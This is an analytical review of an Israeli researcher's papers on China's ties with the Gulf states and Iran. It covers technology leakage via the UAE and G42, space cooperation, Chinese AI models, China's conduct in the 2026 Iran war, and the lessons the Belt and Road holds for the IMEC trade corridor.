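The Abraham Accords of 2020, which opened relations between Israel and several Arab states, gave Israeli companies new partners in the Gulf, some of which also worked with China. In *Relations between China and the Gulf States*, Guzansky and Lavi (2021) extended the concern about exports to third countries, arguing that Israeli technology sold in the Gulf could leak to China and from there to Israel's enemies, above all Iran. They also saw a risk in Gulf investment in Israeli infrastructure such as Haifa Port, because Chinese companies had stakes in some Gulf companies and might one day buy those companies outright.

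Israeli technology would reach Iran this way only if someone in the Gulf passed it to China and China then passed it on. The evidence mostly concerns the first step. Guzansky and Lavi cite a *Wall Street Journal* report from May 2021 that American intelligence agencies feared China might gain access to US technology if the United Arab Emirates (UAE) bought F-35 fighter aircraft. They give no example of Israeli technology taking the same path. They also describe Beijing as carefully balancing its relations with Iran and the Arab Gulf states, which gives China a reason not to hand Tehran whatever it obtains. The danger to Israel's relations with Washington is more plausible, because a leak to China would be enough to damage them.

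They recommended creating a database of all Chinese investments in the region, reviewing Israel's joint technology projects with Gulf states and expected Gulf investments, and strengthening supervision of investments in coordination with Washington. Lavi proposed a similar database for Israeli infrastructure a year later.

In November 2024 the two authors published *The UAE's G42 Group*, which deals with a more concrete case. G42 is an Emirati company that works on AI, large-scale data analysis and cyber technology. Its head, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. In January 2024 a committee of the US House of Representatives began to investigate whether G42 was giving Chinese companies or the Chinese government access to advanced US technology and to data on millions of Americans.

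By then G42 had started to pull back from China. It cut its ties with Huawei in December 2023 and sold its shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in February 2024. Two months later Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the company. Guzansky and Lavi think G42 probably sold the shares to advance its work with Microsoft, which would mean that American pressure and money both contributed to the sale. But G42 still had links to the Chinese companies Tencent, BGI and Sinopharm, and officials in Washington remained skeptical.

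Guzansky and Lavi call Israel's joint ventures with G42 very limited and largely theoretical. An Israeli startup had agreed to develop a COVID-19 breath test with G42, and the Sheba Medical Center had announced joint medical research. By the time of the paper, the only partnership still active was with the venture capital fund Viola Ventures, which was to find engineers and scientists to work in Abu Dhabi. As with Toga, any leak would most plausibly come through people and what they know.

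The INSS paper concludes that Israel should be ready to explain these ties to Washington and should set up a mechanism to evaluate every joint venture between Israeli companies and the UAE "or other countries that engage with China". Taken literally, that phrase covers nearly all of Israel's trading partners, including the United States. A usable mechanism would have to start from the sensitive technologies or the risky partners, but the paper identifies no such technologies and no such partner other than G42.

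### Space cooperation with the UAE

Space research raises the same problem because the UAE works with the United States, Israel and China. Congress first passed the Wolf Amendment in 2011. It stops NASA from working bilaterally with China unless Congress grants a specific waiver, as Axios' *The UAE straddles the line between the U.S. and China in space* (2022) explains. The amendment does not restrict the UAE's choice of partners.

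*China–UAE Space Cooperation: Risk or Opportunity for Israel?*, which is listed among Lavi's publications at INSS, describes how information that NASA and the Israeli Space Agency collect could reach China through the UAE, bypassing the amendment. This could put Israel at risk directly, and could also cause friction with Washington if Israeli technology reached China the same way. The paper also raises the possibility that, if the UAE can cooperate with both the United States and China at once, it might set a precedent for broader space projects that could benefit Israel.

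One Emirati attempt to do this failed. The UAE's Rashid 2 rover was supposed to travel to the Moon's south pole on China's Chang'e 7 mission, under an agreement between the two countries' space agencies. Ling reported in the *South China Morning Post*, citing two anonymous sources, that US restrictions on technology transfer had stopped the plan. If the sources were right, American rules already limit what the UAE can share with China. This makes both hardware leaks and three-way cooperation less likely, though scientific data and know-how are harder to control.

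*Choosing Orbits* (2026), a study of Chinese space diplomacy in the Middle East, argues that US export restrictions make it harder for other countries to cooperate with the United States and may reduce American influence. Countries that can't get American technology have more reason to ask China for it.

### What Lavi has said about AI

Lavi has published very little on AI and nothing on AI safety, meaning whether AI systems do what their developers intend or might cause serious harm by themselves. The most substantial piece, the G42 paper, is mainly about the UAE's relations with Washington and Beijing. The 2019 paper treats AI as one of several technologies that need fast networks and protection from the wrong buyers. The 2021 Gulf paper mentions Chinese interest in 5G and AI as an American concern, and a 2025 chapter on Saudi normalization lists AI and space among the fields in which China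 has tightened its ties with the Gulf.

In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing*, Lavi and Shavit (2026) similarly list China's semiconductor policies among the issues on which Donald Trump achieved no breakthrough that May. They suggest that Beijing wanted regular talks on technological restrictions partly to limit what Washington could do unilaterally. Lavi does not seem to have commented publicly on the army's Chinese cars.

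INSS has published more detailed work on AI by other authors. The acknowledgments in Sobelman's memorandum on national technology policy (INSS, 2024) list Lavi among the Glazer Center staff who helped with it.

Sobelman and Michael Genkin wrote the institute's paper on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew wide attention in January 2025 because it seemed cheap to train. They disagreed with Israel's innovation ministry, which took this as a sign that the country could become a leader in AI without a huge investment. The reported cost of under $6 million covered only the final training run of a different DeepSeek model, V3, and industry estimates that included data centers and staff came to about $500 million. Israel's planned national supercomputer would have only about three quarters of the computing power that DeepSeek said it had used for V3. Sobelman and Genkin wanted Israel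 to build its own infrastructure, a question that Lavi's papers on technology don't address.

In July 2026 Xi Jinping announced a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai and 29 founding members, mostly developing countries. In the paper *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order*, Meny Vaknin (2026) advises Israel not to join at this stage and to deepen its work in Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips, computing and supply chains.

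Vaknin also worries that Israeli companies will come to rely on Chinese AI models because they are cheap and good. Users can download many of these models and run them on their own computers. This makes users less dependent on the supplier, but it does not show that a model is safe for a sensitive system. Vaknin therefore wants a national policy on foreign models, with a risk assessment before government systems, critical infrastructure or defense organizations use one. Segev and Lavi found no such policy for Chinese communications equipment in ports and railways seven years earlier.

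## China, Iran, the Gulf and regional trade routes

Much of Lavi's writing on the wider Middle East compares what China says with what it is willing to do. In August 2024, ten months into the war in Gaza, she said in ICGS's interview *In practical terms, China provides the Palestinians zero support* that China's rhetoric is very pro-Palestinian but that it gives no practical help. In her view, Beijing does not care how the Israeli-Palestinian conflict ends, and its real opponent is the United States, not Israel. She also rejected the idea of an axis of China, Russia and Iran, arguing that they disagree about too much, and called their relationship "more of a marriage of convenience".

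"Zero" is a slight exaggeration, since China had hosted reconciliation talks between the Palestinian factions a month earlier. But hosting talks takes little effort and makes the host look important.

### Iran and the Gulf in figures

Lavi's 2025 chapter on Israeli-Saudi normalization, in a Hebrew INSS volume, gives economic reasons to doubt the axis. She writes that the Gulf states matter far more to China than Iran does, although China seems to support Iran without reservation.

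| Country | Investment by Chinese companies | Chinese exports, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | under $1 billion a year, 2018 to 2022 | about $10 billion |
| Saudi Arabia | $3 billion in 2022 | $43 billion |
| UAE | $12 billion in 2022 | $55 billion |

The investment column compares several years in Iran with a single year in the other two countries, and 2022 may have been unusually good for the UAE. The export figures show the same pattern, however, and China's exports to Iran had fallen from a peak of about $25 billion in 2014. Neither column includes China's imports, which from Iran are mainly oil.

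Lavi found no official Chinese statement on Israeli-Saudi normalization. Chinese researchers generally expected Beijing to support it, perhaps only by abstaining in a UN vote. Lavi concludes that an agreement would help Chinese business by making the region more stable, but that Washington would broker it and Israel and Saudi Arabia would probably move closer to the United States. Riyadh had already shown it was willing to limit its ties with China in return for an American defense pact. China might then have to compensate by moving closer to other Gulf states and even to Iran, which Lavi thinks it would rather not do.

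Lavi suggests two ways to win Chinese support. One is to promise China economic cooperation afterwards, mainly with Saudi Arabia. The other is to coordinate with Washington to let China help build infrastructure for the Palestinian economy after the Gaza war. She sees no reason for Israel to include China in talks on a political settlement. Promising cooperation with Saudi Arabia is clearly difficult, because the United States wanted the Saudis to do less with China.

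Lavi thinks China would like a US-Saudi pact without Israel even less than one with it, because the pact would leave out the Palestinians and reduce China's influence in Riyadh. Even then, she expects China to make angry speeches at the UN and perhaps tacitly support Iranian attempts to disrupt the pact, but not to try to disrupt it itself.

### Three papers on the Iran war

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began attacking Iran and soon killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck the Gulf states, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted their oil exports. China had partners on both sides of the war, and Lavi wrote about its response in March, May and August. Eldad Shavit, one of the editors of the INSS series in which the papers appeared, co-wrote the May paper.

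The March paper, INSS's *China–Iran Relations Put to the Test of War*, asks why Beijing did so little for a country it calls a comprehensive strategic partner. China condemned the strikes and called for a ceasefire, but Lavi found this weak compared with its support for the Palestinians. She offers four explanations:

- Chinese officials were busy with the "Two Sessions", the annual political meetings that opened on March 4.
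- They did not want to quarrel with Washington before Donald Trump's planned visit, or with the Gulf states. China's trade with Saudi Arabia and the UAE was above $100 billion each in 2024, and its trade with Iran was below $15 billion.
- They could probably do business with any regime that emerged in Tehran.
- About half of China's imported oil came through the Strait of Hormuz, but its reserves would last three to six months.

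The first explanation can account for a few weeks of restraint at most, and the restraint lasted for months. The trade figure for Iran also understates how much business the two countries do. China imported about 1.4 million barrels of Iranian crude a day in 2025, according to *Enabling Iran* (2026), a timeline by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Even at $50 a barrel, that comes to about $26 billion a year. A total below $15 billion almost certainly leaves out much of the oil that China buys despite American sanctions. China's trade with the Gulf states would still be much larger if that oil were counted.

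Lavi concluded in March that China had neither the desire nor enough leverage to influence Tehran. Her main worry for Israel was that Iran might turn to China after the war to rebuild its military industry. She advised Israel to warn Beijing, directly and through Washington, that Israel and the United States would not allow this, and to have the subject raised in the talks during Trump's visit.

After Trump visited Beijing in May, Lavi and Shavit compared what each side had wanted with what each announced. Trump said that Xi Jinping supported an open Strait of Hormuz, opposed transit fees there and agreed that Iran must not have nuclear weapons. China had said all this before, and its own statements contained no concrete commitment to press Tehran or cooperate with it less. Trump also said he had discussed easing sanctions on Chinese companies that bought Iranian oil, so Washington may have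 been willing to offer something in return for China's help. Lavi and Shavit found the same gap in trade, where Trump announced that China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft but Boeing described this as a preliminary commitment.

They concluded that the summit had kept communication open and reduced the risk of escalation, but achieved little else. The paper has no separate advice for Israel. Its findings are discouraging for the plan Lavi proposed in March, which relied on Washington to convey a message about Iran.

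By August a ceasefire had begun and ended. In *Action Through Inaction?*, Lavi (2026) argues that China remained relevant to every side, despite giving none of them the support it hoped for, through a strategy with three components. The first is visible diplomacy. When a journalist asked what China had done to end the war, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson listed 26 phone calls by the foreign minister, an envoy's trip and a joint initiative with Pakistan. The second is adjusting the message to the audience. China stressed sovereignty to Iran and took a milder tone with Washington. The third is ambiguity about military involvement. China maintained security ties with both Iran and the Gulf states, and took no official responsibility for reported shipments of dual-use parts and a missile fuel ingredient to Iran.

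Lavi compares this to the Daoist idea of *wu wei*, which she translates as "action without unnecessary intervention", though she does not claim that the Communist Party took its foreign policy from Daoism. Her best example is Trump's praise of Xi for not sending an oil ship escorted by six destroyers. She thinks the approach largely worked but may hurt China later, because both Iran and the Gulf states have learned how little China will risk for them.

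Lavi infers a plan from China's public conduct and its results, and cites no record of what Chinese leaders intended. The evidence fits this account, but it would also fit a cautious government that improvised from week to week.

Lavi advises Israel to look at what China does and refrains from doing, as well as what it says, and to work out in advance which steps China is unlikely to take. She also warns against relying on an old Israeli proposal for a coalition, led by the UAE and Saudi Arabia, that would persuade China to press Tehran. China had held back even while Iran was attacking China's Gulf partners.

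Lavi considered the China–Iran partnership limited both before and after the war, but her explanation changed. In March she wrote that China lacked sufficient leverage over Iran, and in August that it had "significant leverage" but chose not to use it. She does not mention the change, but her later explanation fits the oil trade better. Iran sends about 90 percent of its oil exports to China, while Evron, in *The Israel–Iran War*, puts Iran's share of Chinese oil imports at only 5 to 15 percent.

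Her view of Chinese military aid also shifted. In March she called reports of Chinese weapons unsubstantiated and said some had turned out to be Iranian propaganda. In August she said that if even some of the reports were accurate, they pointed to security assistance just below the level of open involvement. The NESA Center's *China’s Support to Iran Since the 12-Day War* (2026) dates China's shift earlier, saying that the country gradually expanded into security cooperation after Israel's twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025.

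Lavi sees little basis for the claim that China put pressure on Tehran, but she may be too sure of this. The commission's timeline includes a *New York Times* report, citing Iranian officials, that China pushed Iran to accept a two-week ceasefire in April. The report doesn't refute her, since asking for flexibility is much milder than threatening to stop buying oil, but it suggests that China used some influence in private.

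### Has China taken sides against Israel?

Michael Singh argued in November 2023 that China was siding against Israel, in The Washington Institute's *Why China Is Taking Sides Against Israel*. China had refused to condemn Hamas for the October 7 attack, and a week later its foreign minister said that Israel had gone beyond self-defense. Singh saw this as a sharp break with China's earlier detachment from Middle Eastern conflicts. RAND's *China Is Burning All Its Bridges with Israel* (2024) argues that China opposes any Israeli military operation, even in self-defense, and is strengthening its partnership with Iran, together with Russia, in an "axis of resistance" against the United States.

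The two camps disagree less about motive than these titles suggest. Singh also thinks Beijing aimed to undermine Washington, and Chatham House's *China’s approach to the war in Gaza is not anti-Israel* (2023) makes the same argument. Lavi was on the team that produced INSS's *Iran’s Relations with China and Russia Following the Israel–Iran War* (2025), which describes Iran as a junior partner in a coalition against the West. That is close to the axis she had rejected a year earlier. The more important disagreement is about whether the motive matters to Israel, given that a missile with Chinese parts is just as dangerous to Tel Aviv even if China supplied them to weaken the United States.

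Speeches can't settle whether China is only exploiting the conflict or has taken sides, because either would explain them. It would be more informative to see what China does once helping Iran endangers its relations with Washington or the Gulf. It should keep helping if it has taken sides, and pull back if it hasn't.

China's record so far is mixed. In March it abstained on a Security Council resolution condemning Iran's attacks on the Gulf states, which let the resolution pass. In April it vetoed a resolution calling on countries to cooperate in defensive action to open the Strait of Hormuz. The veto protected Iran, although China needed the strait open. Lavi's August paper does not discuss the veto. In May China ordered people and companies on its territory not to comply with American sanctions on five buyers and refiners of Iranian oil. It had never used that power before, but the order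 also protected its own companies.

Evidence of military help has grown since Lavi's August paper. In September, *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year* in The Times of Israel summarized a *Wall Street Journal* report based on Iranian customs data. According to the report, about 1,300 air shipments containing dual-use parts for drones and missiles had gone from China to Iran's Defense Ministry in the first half of 2026. Mahan Air, an Iranian airline under American sanctions, had increased its flights from China from four a week to about 27.

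China may also send Iran weapons. Ynetnews' *China reportedly plans to send Iran hundreds of missiles despite Trump warning* (2026) relays a July Reuters report about a planned delivery of up to 400 portable air-defense systems, which Beijing denied. Days earlier, Trump had said Xi promised him that neither China nor Chinese companies would arm Iran. If Trump's account is right, a delivery would break an explicit commitment, which is rarer in Chinese diplomacy than a vague statement with no follow-through.

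China said a great deal about the Palestinian issue but did very little, whereas it appears to have done more with Iran than it said. Lavi's advice to watch what China does still holds, but following it now leads to a less reassuring conclusion than it did in 2024.

None of this proves that the Chinese government ordered the shipments. Yaakov Amidror, a former Israeli national security adviser, said in November that Iran could not have resumed missile production without Chinese help, but he did not know whether the help came from China's civilian or military sector. Still, Chinese officials very likely knew about the flights, because 27 a week left from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou.

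China's ambassador to Israel, Xiao Junzheng, called such allegations baseless in The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese Israel envoy rejects claims Beijing provides military assistance to Iran*. He said he thought the Israeli government would let China know if anyone had evidence of lethal weapons. Israel could give China shipment records and see whether the flights stop. If they did, that would support Lavi's view that China will not give up much for Iran. If they continued, "limited partnership" would still describe what China risks, but would understate what Iran gains.

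Al-Monitor's *What Israel's election means for its China ties* (2026) argues that American pressure and China's ties with Tehran would constrain any Israeli prime minister. It was written as that October's vote ended in deadlock.

### What IMEC can learn from the Belt and Road

In her latest paper, *Not Starting from Scratch*, Lavi (2026) asks which lessons from the first decade of China's Belt and Road Initiative (BRI) apply to the India-Middle East-Europe Economic Corridor (IMEC). Seven countries and the European Union announced IMEC, a planned trade route, in September 2023.

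Lavi begins by disputing the common view that Beijing dictated the BRI. Xi announced it without a list of projects or a timetable, and many projects later counted as part of it predated it. Local governments, companies, banks and host countries added others for their own reasons. This helped the BRI grow fast and expand into digital networks, health and space, but it also meant that lenders financed projects that were badly managed or could not pay for themselves. Lavi argues that some failures critics blame on central control came from too little of it. Beijing later tightened its oversight, and from 2021 Xi promoted "small and beautiful" projects.

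Her best evidence is a 2026 study in the journal *Transport Policy*, which covers 105 countries from 2007 to 2023. Countries that joined the BRI got better physical infrastructure, more container traffic and better shipping connections. They showed no significant improvement in customs efficiency, logistics services, cargo tracking or punctuality, and paperwork delays make a new port much less useful.

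Lavi wants IMEC's members to agree on customs procedures, standards and data exchange while they build. Countries that join late may have to adapt to rules that others have written. She suggests that members could start with border crossings, local rail lines or links between ports and logistics hubs instead of waiting for a master plan, as long as each project is worth having even if the rest of the corridor is late. They should check demand, financing and viability before admitting a project, and they need a mechanism to coordinate the projects.

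Lavi also advises against trying to exclude China. COSCO has about 10.6 percent of the world's container fleet capacity, and China has roughly 85 percent of manufacturing capacity in the solar supply chain. Chinese goods and equipment will be on the route anyway, so members should decide where to allow a Chinese presence and on what conditions. She took much the same approach to Bayport.

The lessons about customs and project selection would apply to almost any corridor. Gradual growth is harder to copy, because the BRI could work with a loose structure while China supplied money and political direction. Lavi recognizes that IMEC has no country in that role. But she does not answer the hardest questions for a corridor run by several states: who would manage the coordination mechanism, who would pay for it, and what it could do if a member refused to build its section.

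The American Council on Foreign Relations describes a discouraging precedent in BIMSTEC, a group of countries around the Bay of Bengal that includes India. The group held four summits in twenty-four years, and the framework agreement that most members signed in 2004 had still not produced a free trade area.

Lavi's requirement that each piece be valuable by itself creates another difficulty, because a corridor needs cross-border links, and governments deciding separately are least likely to build those. A railway inside Saudi Arabia may well pay for itself, but a line to the border is worth much less until the neighboring country builds its half. An overland route from the Gulf to an Israeli port would also depend on relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia, which the paper does not discuss.

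An interactive map from May 2026, which INSS lists among Lavi's publications, shows existing and planned transport, communications and energy infrastructure across the Middle East. Users can view each layer separately or combine them. The map could help planners find missing connections.
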